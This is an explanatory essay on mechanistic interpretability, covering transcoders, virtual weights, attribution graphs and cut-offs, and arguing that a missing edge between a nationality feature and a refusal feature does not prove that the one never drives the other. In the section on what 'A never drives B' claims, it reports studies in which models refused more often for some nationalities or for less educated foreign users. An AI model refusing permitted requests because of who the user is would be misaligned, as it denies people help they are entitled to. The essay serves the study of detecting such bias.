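# Why a missing edge in a feature graph need not mean missing influence

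## Features, weights and edges: how a feature graph is built

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this using millions or billions of learned numbers, which were not chosen to be understandable to people. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from these numbers what procedure a trained network carries out. One of its products is the feature graph, whose nodes are features and whose edges are weights between them. Features are units that ideally each represent one interpretable concept and are off on most inputs.

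Suppose feature A is active when a text reveals the user's nationality, and feature B, when active, pushes the model towards declining a request. Someone worried that the model declines requests because of users' nationality would look for an edge from A to B. How much the absence of that edge should reassure them depends on what the builder of the graph computed and what the builder then discarded.

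### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and send it through a stack of layers. Feature graphs are based on the description of that stack in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector (its embedding). Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

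The layers alternate between two sorts. Attention layers move information between tokens: each of their "heads" takes something from the streams of earlier tokens and adds it to the stream of the present one. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") work on one token at a time. They consist of neurons, and a neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and writes a fixed vector scaled by the result. With x for the stream at one token, a pair of layers does this:

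x_mid = x_pre + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Reading and writing are both linear, so one can calculate the connection between two layers by multiplying their weights, even when many other layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues called the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights "virtual weights". They are computed from the model's stored weights and are not stored themselves. A feature graph applies the same idea to individual features.

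### Why features and not neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This makes them a poor choice of nodes, even though the model already has them. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks.

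In one experiment, a network had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the experimenters made the concepts rarer, the network stored more of them, but with some overlap. Because of the overlap, one active concept makes several others look faintly active. This causes little error as long as few concepts are present at once, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of the faint signal.

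The residual stream of a real model may well be crowded in the same way. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

### The transcoder

To get cleaner nodes, researchers train a second network. A transcoder imitates one MLP layer, with far more units than the layer has neurons and only a few of them active at a time. Others had proposed the idea, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked it out and built a method of circuit analysis on it. Their transcoder has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

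z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the MLP layer and z is the list of feature activations. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a row of W_enc, and a decoder vector, which is a column of W_dec. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature responds to the stream, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the stream when it is on. Training minimises the squared difference between TC(x) and the true output MLP(x), plus a penalty on the total activation, which keeps most features at zero. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 features per stream dimension. For GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 768 dimensions, this gives 24,576 features per layer.

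The quantity inside the brackets, the encoder vector times x plus a constant called the bias, is the feature's pre-activation. ReLU turns it into an activation by replacing negative values with zero:

ReLU(u) = max(0, u)

Many newer transcoders use a stricter function, JumpReLU, which has a positive threshold θ (theta) that the feature learns in training:

JumpReLU(u) = u if u is above θ, and 0 otherwise

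With θ at 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.4 gives an activation of 0, and one of 0.6 gives 0.6. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU for sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct a model's activity at one point instead of imitating a layer. The aim was to remove false activations, which occur with ReLU because the pre-activation is low but not always negative when a concept is absent. Lowering the bias removes them but also shrinks every correct activation, whereas a separate threshold leaves the correct ones unchanged. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also uses JumpReLU in Google's open collection of autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

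Whether transcoders are the right units is less settled than it looked in 2024. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder vectors both line up with the same neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models they studied, these "neuron features" made up between 58% and 83% of all feature activations, depending on model size. Keeping only the most active neurons, with a small trained correction, also matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did. Transcoders were still better at reconstructing the layer's output and picking out narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on its phrase in about three out of four cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

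They found that only the neuron features reappeared reliably when training started from a different random seed. If A or B is not a neuron feature, a missing edge between them describes one transcoder from one training run, and it may or may not also describe the model.

### From two vectors to one weight

The attraction of transcoders for graph-building is a small piece of algebra, which is also due to Dunefsky and colleagues. Let B sit in a later layer than A, and write e_B for B's encoder vector and d_A for A's decoder vector. B's pre-activation is e_B · x plus a bias, where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. But x is itself a sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, so the dot product splits into one term for each of them. Take the term for A's layer and put the transcoder in place of the MLP. The layer's output then becomes a sum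 of decoder vectors, each scaled by its feature's activation, and A's part of it is

contribution of A to B = z_A × (d_A · e_B)

The dot product d_A · e_B is the virtual weight from A to B, the amount that one unit of A's activation adds directly to B's pre-activation. Both vectors are fixed after training, so this weight is the same for every input, while the activation z_A varies.

Dunefsky and colleagues state the result for B's activation rather than its pre-activation, which requires them to ignore the bias and assume that B is already on, so that the ReLU passes the value through unchanged. Both versions also rely on two approximations. The transcoder only approximates the MLP layer, and they treat the factor by which normalisation rescales the stream before each layer as a constant, although it varies with the input.

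They wanted a number that holds for all inputs because experiments on single inputs leave so much open. An experiment on one text may show that an earlier feature for Polish surnames helps to switch on some later feature. It does not settle whether English surnames would do the same in another text, or whether there are texts in which the Polish surnames have no such effect. (The example is not far-fetched. In GPT-2 small they found a feature whose strongest input tokens include "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which is not far from a nationality detector.)

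A stream with only three dimensions is enough to show the arithmetic. Let

d_A = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and e_B = (0.5, −0.3, 0.8)

The virtual weight is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0 × 0.8 = 0.30 − 0.24 + 0 = 0.06. On an input where A's activation is 5, A adds 5 × 0.06 = 0.30 to B's pre-activation. A third feature, C, detects a mention of weapons and has decoder vector (0.2, −0.4, 0.9). Its virtual weight to B is 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.72 = 0.94, so at an activation of 2 it contributes 1.88. If B has a bias of −1 and a threshold of 0.5, and nothing else has written to the stream, B's pre-activation is 0.30 + 1.88 − 1 = 1.18 and B turns on. C's weight is about sixteen times A's, but its contribution on this input is only about six times as large because A is more active.

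The formula changes slightly for the cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used for their work at the AI company Anthropic. A cross-layer feature reads the stream at one layer but writes to the output of that MLP layer and of every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. This shortens the graph. Models often amplify the same concept layer after layer, and with ordinary transcoders the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features of the first layer. By the time the stream reaches B, it holds everything that A has written on the way, so the virtual weight uses the sum of those decoder vectors:

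V_AB = (sum of A's decoder vectors for the layers from A's own up to the one before B's) · e_B

Suppose feature A is in layer 3 and feature B is in layer 6. A writes (0.6, 0.8, 0) to layer 3, (0.1, 0.5, 0) to layer 4 and (0, 0.2, 0.1) to layer 5. These vectors contribute 0.06, −0.10 and 0.02 to the virtual weight from A to B, which is therefore −0.02. This total is closer to zero than two of the three contributions because they partly cancel.

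### Three kinds of path and two kinds of graph

A feature graph describes a replacement model, which is the original model with every MLP layer swapped for its transcoder. The replacement model only approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer research model using 10 million cross-layer features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on half of their test prompts.

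Within that replacement model, they distinguish three kinds of path by which A can affect B on a given prompt. On a residual-direct path, A writes to a single token's residual stream and B reads from the same stream. On an attention-direct path, one or more attention heads move what A wrote, typically to a later token, before B reads it. An indirect path goes through other features, as when A activates some feature M and M writes what B reads. Direct influence, which passes through no other feature, includes the residual-direct and attention-direct paths, while total influence includes all three.

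The virtual weight covers only the residual-direct path, which is a severe restriction in the running example. A user may mention being Brazilian in the first sentence of a long message, while B matters at the end, where the model begins its reply. A and B are then active at different tokens, so no residual-direct path connects them on that prompt. A can influence B there only through attention, whose strength depends on the input.

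Researchers draw two kinds of feature graph, and a missing edge means something different in each. In an input-invariant graph, the nodes are all the features of the replacement model, or a chosen subset, and the edges are virtual weights. Researchers can draw this graph without running a prompt.

An attribution graph is built for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues run the model on the prompt, hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took, and add the transcoder's reconstruction error back as a constant. Each feature's pre-activation is then the sum of its incoming edges, plus any bias. An edge is the source feature's activation times a weight that includes the attention-direct paths as well as the residual-direct one, so in this respect the attribution graph is the fuller of the two. But its only nodes are the features active on that prompt, the input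 tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. If the user never mentioned a nationality, A is not in the graph, and the missing edge shows only that A was off.

### The cut-off

Both kinds of graph are far too large to look at in full. The 10 million features of the 18-layer model, spread evenly over its 17 MLP layers, form about 47 trillion pairs in which one feature is in an earlier layer than the other. Even for a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) lists roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The builder therefore picks a cut-off, draws the connections above it as edges and leaves out the rest.

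The rules for doing this differ a good deal:

- Dunefsky and colleagues trace backwards from a feature and at each step keep only a fixed number of paths, those with the largest contributions.
- Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes of an attribution graph by their influence on the output and keep those that carry about 80% of it, then keep the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. The typical result has a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.
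- *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) starts from the 4,096 most influential features and prunes to 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence.
- Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, work on virtual weights alone, and count an earlier feature as connected to a later one only if the weight is a statistical outlier, with a cut-off of three standard deviations.

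Golimblevskaia and colleagues explicitly assume that only outlying weights reflect meaningful structure, and they check the resulting descriptions by running the model. This approach is sensible for finding tokens that reliably switch a feature on, but their rule does not test whether a connection is absent. If the weights into B followed a normal curve exactly, a cut-off of three standard deviations would discard 99.7% of them, regardless of their effect.

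Almost none of the discarded weights are zero. A virtual weight is a dot product of two trained vectors, so it is zero only if they are exactly perpendicular, and ordinary training doesn't enforce that. Superposition makes exact perpendicularity less likely, because a stream with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, while a single layer's transcoder has 24,576 features. Two random directions of length one in that space have a dot product of typical size 1/√768, or about 0.036, so the 0.06 in the worked example would be unremarkable there. Ameisen and colleagues say of their millions of features that "they will all be connected", and when they plotted the virtual weights of a sample of 1,000 features, small values dominated. Some of these connections, including some large ones, are interference weights, which do nothing useful for the model, but you can't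 identify them from a weight's size alone.

The weights have no gap between large and small where a cut-off would naturally go. Turner and colleagues looked at all the direct weights from one token, "IN", to the possible outputs and found an approximately normal distribution, with a median about a third the size of the largest weight. Any cut-off would therefore separate some weights that hardly differ.

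The weight from A to B is truly zero when the architecture leaves no route between them, for instance because B is in the same layer as A or an earlier one, or when someone has deliberately forced the weight to zero in training. Otherwise, a missing edge in an input-invariant graph means that the weight is below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.1, the graph omits the edge from A to B in the worked example, but A still adds 0.30 to B's pre-activation whenever A's activation is 5.

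## What "A never drives B" claims, and the steps needed to reach it

Developers can test whether a model refuses more requests from users of one country than another, and some models do. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a foreign user with little education, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. It refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on certain topics, including nuclear power, weapons and female health. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such gap. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 times on North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 times on American ones, while two other models never refused.

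Tests like these cover only the prompts that were tried, so a developer who finds no difference on ten thousand prompts could still find one on the next. Virtual weights are the same for every input. If the developer could use them to show that the nationality feature A cannot affect the declining feature B, that conclusion would also hold for untested prompts.

Even then, the proof would cover only one pair of features. Large transcoders tend to divide a concept among many features. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A may likewise be one of several nationality features, and B one of many that promote declining, so the developer would need the same proof for every such pair.

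### Direct and total influence

"A drives B" is a causal claim, and the usual way to make such a claim precise is to imagine an intervention. Judea Pearl's *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995) describes a system as a set of equations, one for each variable. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. For feature A, this means setting its activation by hand, regardless of what its encoder and threshold would have produced. The rest of the model then runs as usual, so later features, attention patterns and normalisation all respond.

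The total influence of A on B is the resulting difference in B. With u_B for B's pre-activation, and a and a′ for two values of A,

total influence = u_B(set A = a′) − u_B(set A = a)

To find A's direct influence, one changes A in the same way but holds every other feature at the value it had when A was a. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the standard example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which encourage thrombosis, so its direct effect is harmful and its indirect effect is protective.

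Features can oppose each other in the same way. In the worked example, the virtual weight from A to B was 0.06. Suppose A also feeds an intermediate feature M with a weight of 0.3, and M feeds B with a weight of −0.2. M has no other input, no bias and a threshold of zero. Raising A from 0 to 5 then adds 0.30 to B's pre-activation directly. It also raises M to 1.5, which adds 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.30. The two effects cancel, so A has no total influence on B even though it has a direct influence.

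Which of the two matters depends on why one is asking. Pearl cites a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court on employment discrimination. The test was whether the employer would have acted the same if the employee's race, sex or national origin had been different "and everything else had been the same". This test concerns direct influence and excludes any effect through the employee's qualifications. A developer could similarly reason that nationality may properly affect a reply about visa rules through a feature for immigration law.

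The analogy is risky, though, because an intermediate feature in a graph may not resemble a qualification. It could represent "suspicious user", in which case the model discriminates through the indirect path. Whether a path counts as direct also depends on the transcoder. On one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues examined, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

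As long as attention and normalisation stay fixed, B's pre-activation is a plain sum, so A's direct influence on it is the same whatever values the other features are held at. A's direct influence on B's activation can depend on those values, because B has a threshold. Pearl illustrates this kind of dependence with a patient who takes aspirin only while on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug has a direct effect if the aspirin is held at a normal dose, but none if it is held at zero.

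### How much, on which inputs, in which model

The word "drives" also doesn't specify how large a change in B has to be. If A is at 5 and nothing else has written to the stream, B's pre-activation rises from its bias of −1 to −0.70. That is still below B's threshold of 0.5, so B stays off and the model's behaviour is the same. Someone who cares about refusals will mostly want to know whether A can switch B on.

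"Never" could mean on no input at all or on no typical input. Epidemiologists face the same choice with people instead of inputs. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020) explain in *Causal Diagrams* that one variable affects another in a population if changing it would change the other for at least one person. The average effect can still be zero, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Similarly, A could raise B in questions about chemistry, lower it in questions about visas, and have no effect on average. The choice of test inputs also matters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that a foreign origin made much less difference for users with more formal education, so a test set of well-educated users would have missed most of the effect.

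Lastly, the claim may be about either the replacement model or the original. The original model contains neither A nor B. To set A there, an experimenter multiplies the change in A's activation by its decoder vector and adds the result to the MLP layer's output, then measures B by applying its encoder to the resulting stream. With cross-layer features, this can count the same effect twice, because in the original model, what A writes to one layer may help cause what it writes to the next. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs once and holding them fixed over a range of layers. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so their standard experiment measures less than total influence. They warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute a different function from the original and fail on unfamiliar inputs.

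The strongest claim about total influence takes the demanding option each time. It says that in the original model, for every input x, every token t and every two settings a and a′ of A,

u_B(x, t; set A = a) = u_B(x, t; set A = a′)

A setting here assigns A a value at each token, from zero to the highest activation it can reach. Hardly any virtual weight is exactly zero, so the claim is almost certainly false for most pairs that the architecture connects. Useful versions allow some tolerance. A developer might claim that the two sides never differ by more than a small amount ε, or that no setting of A moves B across its threshold. Both versions still cover every input, but neither rules out influences that cancel, like those of A and M, so a developer who also wants to rule out direct influence has to claim that separately.

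### The inference in five premises

Suppose the developer finds no edge from A to B in an input-invariant graph, which means only that the virtual weight is below the cut-off. To conclude that A never drives B, they need five premises:

1. A weight below the cut-off has a negligible effect, alone and together with others. This rules out a small weight that matters because A is very active, as well as a crowd of small weights that all push B the same way.
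2. No chain of other features carries the effect. Otherwise A could turn on a feature such as M, which may have a strong edge to B.
3. Thresholds do not magnify the effect. If B is just short of its threshold, a tiny push can take it from off to fully on, and the same goes for any feature between A and B.
4. The graph contains every route. The developer has to exclude influence that travels through attention, and influence in the original model that the transcoders fail to reproduce.
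5. What holds on tested inputs holds on all. This excludes an untested input on which A is unusually active, or on which an unusual combination of other features is present.

The fifth premise is needed because A's activation depends on the input, even though virtual weights don't. With a cut-off of 0.1, and A never above 5, the missing edge hides a contribution of at most 0.5. But the maximum of 5 was measured on a collection of texts. If A reaches 12 on a text outside that collection, the limit rises to 1.2, which is more than enough to matter to a feature with a threshold of 0.5.

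Weaker readings of the claim need fewer premises. A claim that excludes only direct influence does not need the second premise, and if it is also limited to B's pre-activation, it does not need the third. A claim about the replacement model needs the fourth premise for attention but not for reconstruction error, and a claim about inputs like those already tested does not need the fifth. With all these limits, the claim is only that A adds little directly to B's pre-activation in the replacement model on familiar inputs. This falls well short of guaranteeing that the model will not refuse people because of their nationality.

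The premises are also independent, so evidence for one does little to support the others. A developer could show that every weight below the cut-off is harmless and still be wrong about A because of a path through M. If a premise fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the missing edge is no longer a reason to believe it.

### Missing arrows in causal diagrams

People who know causal diagrams from statistics or epidemiology may make this inference too readily, because a missing arrow in those diagrams does mean that there is no direct effect. Pearl writes that a diagram's missing links convey its main assumptions, which he calls "negative causal assertions". His example is a study of whether fumigating soil increases the yield of oats by killing eelworms. The diagram has no arrow from the eelworm population before treatment to the yield. The investigator thereby asserts that those eelworms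 affect the yield only through later populations, which rules out a direct effect but not an indirect one. This assertion rests on knowledge of eelworms and oats, and the diagram does not confirm it.

Under this convention, whoever omits an arrow must justify the omission. Suzuki and colleagues advise drawing an arrow whenever a direct effect on even one individual seems possible, however small, or whenever the researcher is unwilling to assume that there is none. A feature graph has the opposite default, since its builder includes a connection only if it is large enough.

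Some causal diagrams depart from the convention. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), which models the risk of cardiovascular disease, acknowledges that an omitted arrow normally means "precisely no causal effect" but omits arrows when the literature offers no evidence for them, such as one from systolic blood pressure to body mass index. This is closer to a feature graph, but those modellers looked for evidence of an effect and found none, whereas the builder of a feature graph has calculated a nonzero weight from A to B and dropped it for being small.

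### The case for the inference

There are still good reasons to expect most missing edges to be harmless. Features are off nearly all the time. In Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders, an average of 88 features out of 10 million were active at a token in the 18-layer model, and 235 out of 30 million in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A weight does nothing while its source feature is off, so of the millions of small weights leading into B, only a few dozen or a few hundred can act through the residual stream at any one token.

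Many small weights may never have any effect. The same researchers took 1,000 features that were active on arithmetic prompts and checked, over about 150 million tokens, which of their connections joined two features that were ever active together. Among the smallest weights, often fewer than 10% did. A missing edge picked at random is therefore probably between two unrelated features. But A and B are not a random pair. The developer is interested in them because users do mention their nationality in requests that a model might decline.

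Experiments provide support too. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the attribution graph and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The graph's estimates of influence ranked the effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement), and few pairs with a low estimate showed a large effect. Those estimates add up all the paths through the graph, so the result is better evidence for trusting a low total than for trusting a single missing edge.

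The best case for reading global weights comes from two-digit addition. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b between 0 and 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of them. They could plot each feature's activation for every pair of numbers, which made its role on these prompts much easier to identify. When they drew the virtual weights between these features, most of the edges made sense. Features that detect one of the two numbers feed "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5.

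For the prompt 36+59, the attribution graph showed one pathway for the last digit of the sum and largely separate pathways for its approximate size. When the researchers inhibited the feature for the 6 in 36, the last-digit pathway weakened, the size pathways stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. On this one prompt, the lack of strong connections between two parts of the graph did go with a lack of strong influence.

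Dunefsky and colleagues had similar success with GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. They took the features that matter most for this task and traced their strongest fixed connections back through one attention head. The connections led to features for two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

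Both results mainly concern the edges that are present. They indicate that large weights among suitably chosen features tend to be meaningful, but small weights could be meaningful too. Success is also much rarer outside such narrow tasks. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret the global inputs to Haiku's "harmful requests" features, which came from features for specific kinds of harm, but they found most global connections hard to understand. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference weights was the main reason their group at Anthropic turned to graphs of single prompts.

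The fifth premise is also easy to satisfy for addition, because the 10,000 prompts cover every case, whereas there is no complete list of the messages in which a user might reveal their nationality.

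## Small weights that matter, alone and in sum

The developer's first premise was that a weight below the cut-off has a negligible effect, both alone and together with other small weights. This is doubtful even for a single weight, because its effect also depends on how active the source feature becomes, and the cut-off is applied only to the weight. In the worked example, a cut-off of 0.1 hides A's contribution of 0.30 to B. The same cut-off would keep a weight of 0.5 from a feature whose activation never exceeds 0.1, although that weight adds at most 0.05.

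The size of a weight also depends partly on how the feature is scaled. Doubling A's encoder vector, bias and threshold and halving its decoder vector doubles A's activation on every input and halves its virtual weights, but A writes exactly what it wrote before. Training does not have to settle on one scale. Ameisen and colleagues and Turner and colleagues both penalise each feature's activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vector, and that product is the same at every scale. Two transcoders could therefore compute the same function while one has a weight of 0.12 from A to B, above the cut-off, and the other has 0.06. A builder can fix the scale, for instance by giving every decoder vector length one, but features will still differ in how active they become.

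### Interference weights

A cut-off by size would still be defensible if most large weights were useful and most small ones were interference weights, which exist because features share too few dimensions. Olah and colleagues built a toy model in which one can check whether it is possible to distinguish interference weights from the rest by size.

They started from a function with 128 inputs and 128 outputs whose connections they had chosen themselves:

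y = ReLU(Rx − 0.1)

R is a table of 128 by 128 weights, nearly all of them zero. The nonzero ones lie in eight blocks, each joining 16 inputs to 16 outputs, and only about a tenth of the entries in a block are nonzero. This gives roughly 205 real connections out of 16,384 possible ones. Olah and colleagues then trained a network to imitate the function while passing everything through 16 dimensions:

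h = W_down x

y′ = ReLU(W_up h + b)

This network's virtual weights are the entries of the product W_up W_down. Sixteen dimensions are too few to reproduce R, so inputs and outputs that are unconnected in R still get virtual weights. These interference weights overlapped in size with the real ones.

The group built this version to reproduce the overlap they had seen in a real one-layer language model, where a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) had sensible and senseless connections over the same range of sizes. A simpler version, in which the network only had to copy its inputs, did not show this kind of overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that no size threshold separates the sensible connections from the senseless ones.

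There are at least two ways to define which weights are interference. One is to compare each observed weight with the weight that training would produce if every feature had its own dimension, and call the difference interference. A single weight can then be part real and part interference. Another is to delete the weight and call it real if the network's loss (its average error) rises, or interference if the loss stays the same or falls.

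Olah and colleagues describe their note as very preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in it. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the toy model from the note's description and reproduced its behaviour with one change: they kept W_down fixed during training.

Interference weights are part of the network and take part in its computation. Olah and colleagues think these weights can probably be ignored when studying whether a model is aligned, because the weights are essentially noise, though they say they are not fully convinced. Their reasoning fits a search for mechanisms the model learned because they are useful, but the developer has a different question. If an accidental weight from a nationality feature tips the model into declining a request, the user gets the same refusal as if training had favoured that weight.

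### Weighting by coactivation

Since an effect depends on activations too, one remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how the two features behave on real text. Ameisen and colleagues call their version target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. For A and B it is

TWERA_AB = V_AB × E[z_A z_B] / E[z_B]

where E is an average over a large collection of text. The fraction is A's average activation, with each token counted in proportion to B's activation there.

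Suppose B is active on three tokens, with activations of 1, 1 and 2, and A's activations on them are 5, 0 and 4. The fraction is (5 + 0 + 8) / 4 = 3.25. A's weight to B is 0.06, so its TWERA is 0.06 × 3.25 = 0.195. Another feature, D, has a weight of 0.9 to B, but its activations on the three tokens are 0, 0 and 0.1, so its TWERA is 0.9 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.045. A's TWERA is more than four times D's, even though its weight is one-fifteenth as large.

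Ameisen and colleagues tried this on a feature that promotes the name of a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. When they sorted by TWERA instead, most of the unrelated features dropped out, while one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top. Many extremely small virtual weights also had high TWERA values, so a cut-off by size would have deleted them.

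This finding counts against the premise, but TWERA is a calculated average, and a high value does not show that changing the source would change what the model does. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also object that TWERA can differ greatly from the underlying weights and depends on the dataset used to compute it.

A low TWERA also does not show that A has no influence. If A suppresses B so effectively that the two are never active on the same token, z_A z_B is always zero, and so is the TWERA. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure handles inhibition badly.

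Scores of this kind are more useful for drawing circuits than for inferring that an influence is absent. In their toy model, Olah and colleagues compared raw size, TWERA and two similar scores by precision (the share of selected weights that are real) and recall (the share of real weights that are selected). They then replaced recall with the amount of loss that the selected weights account for, because missing an important weight is worse than missing a minor one, and the scores looked much more promising on this measure. The measure is sensible for finding the main parts of a mechanism, but a developer who reads a missing edge as a missing influence relies on recall, because they will wrongly rule out an influence whenever a real weight isn't selected.

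### Every weight in a one-layer model

Turner and colleagues looked for interference in the one-layer transformer, trained on ordinary text and code, whose 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate its MLP layer. They left normalisation out of the design, so each direct path is exactly a fixed product of matrices.

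They gave every weight a score for effectiveness, meaning the size of its effect on the model's predictions. It estimates how far the predicted probabilities would move if one removed the weight. The unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the model's loss. For a weight w that leads to a possible next token, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ w² × E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to that token. Even a large weight scores close to zero if its source is rarely active, or if p is almost 0 or almost 1 whenever the source is active.

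Effectiveness does not distinguish good effects from bad ones, so Turner and colleagues also defined a weight's helpfulness as the average rise in loss from removing it. Harmful weights have negative values. They computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights, using about 537 million tokens of text. Helpfulness took too much compute to measure for every weight, so they estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens.

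Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in capitalised titles of academic papers and is split into pieces for the model. After the piece "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the predictions, it makes them worse. It seldom changes them much, because other paths through the model outweigh it. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and puts "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

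The weights from "IN" differ far less in size than in effect, so size cannot account for most of the variation in effect. Their median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum, and the whole range covers ten orders of magnitude. Across the model, Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size. For one feature that responds to line breaks, the weight from the newline token is among the small ones but is also one of the most helpful.

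Size is sometimes a good guide. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights lead to Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. But for a feature that responds to the endings of French and other European words, the largest weights lead to Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. The two cases can't be told apart by the sizes alone.

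Turner and colleagues then deleted weights in bulk, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had set aside:

- Deleting 45% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.00015 nats.
- Deleting 70% raised it by about 0.01 nats.
- Deleting 85% raised it by about 0.07 nats.

The intact model's loss was 3.38 nats, so even the last of these is a small change. Deleting the same number of weights, chosen by size, did far more damage at every level.

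This is the best evidence for a version of the first premise. The experiment removes some 232 million weights at once when it deletes 70%, so it tests their combined effect as well as their separate ones. But it supports a cut-off based on measured effects, whereas the builder of an input-invariant graph uses one based on weight size. The loss is also averaged over tokens, so a rise of 0.01 nats could mean a tiny change everywhere or a rise of 10 nats on one token in a thousand. If users rarely mention their nationality in a request that the model might decline, the effect on those requests would barely change the average.

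A small share of the weights holds most of the sampled helpfulness, but many others each add a little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights hold 90% of the total positive helpfulness and 13.6% hold 99%. In a model with 331 million virtual weights, that is about 8 million and 45 million weights, respectively. Nearly half of the sampled weights (47.6%) had positive average helpfulness.

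These totals add up effects that the researchers measured by removing one weight at a time, but removing many together can have a different effect. To account for this, Arora and colleagues learned a ranking of all the weights in their copy of the toy model. At each training step they picked a random number k, kept roughly the k highest-ranked weights, suppressed the others, and adjusted the ranking to lower the loss. This ranking identified the real connections much better than raw size or TWERA did. When they kept only the top-ranked weights, the loss fell below that of the intact network, which shows that the interference weights they had removed were harmful in combination.

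### Two hundred small contributions

Suppose 200 features are active upstream of B. Each has an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.01 to B, so each adds 0.01 to B's pre-activation. B has no bias, no other input and an activation threshold of 1.5. With a cut-off of 0.05, the graph shows no edge into B. But B's pre-activation is 200 × 0.01 = 2.0, which is above the threshold, so B is active.

Two hundred active sources is plausible, since an average of 235 features are active per token in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Of these, only the ones in layers before B's can feed B, but attention can also bring in what features wrote at earlier tokens.

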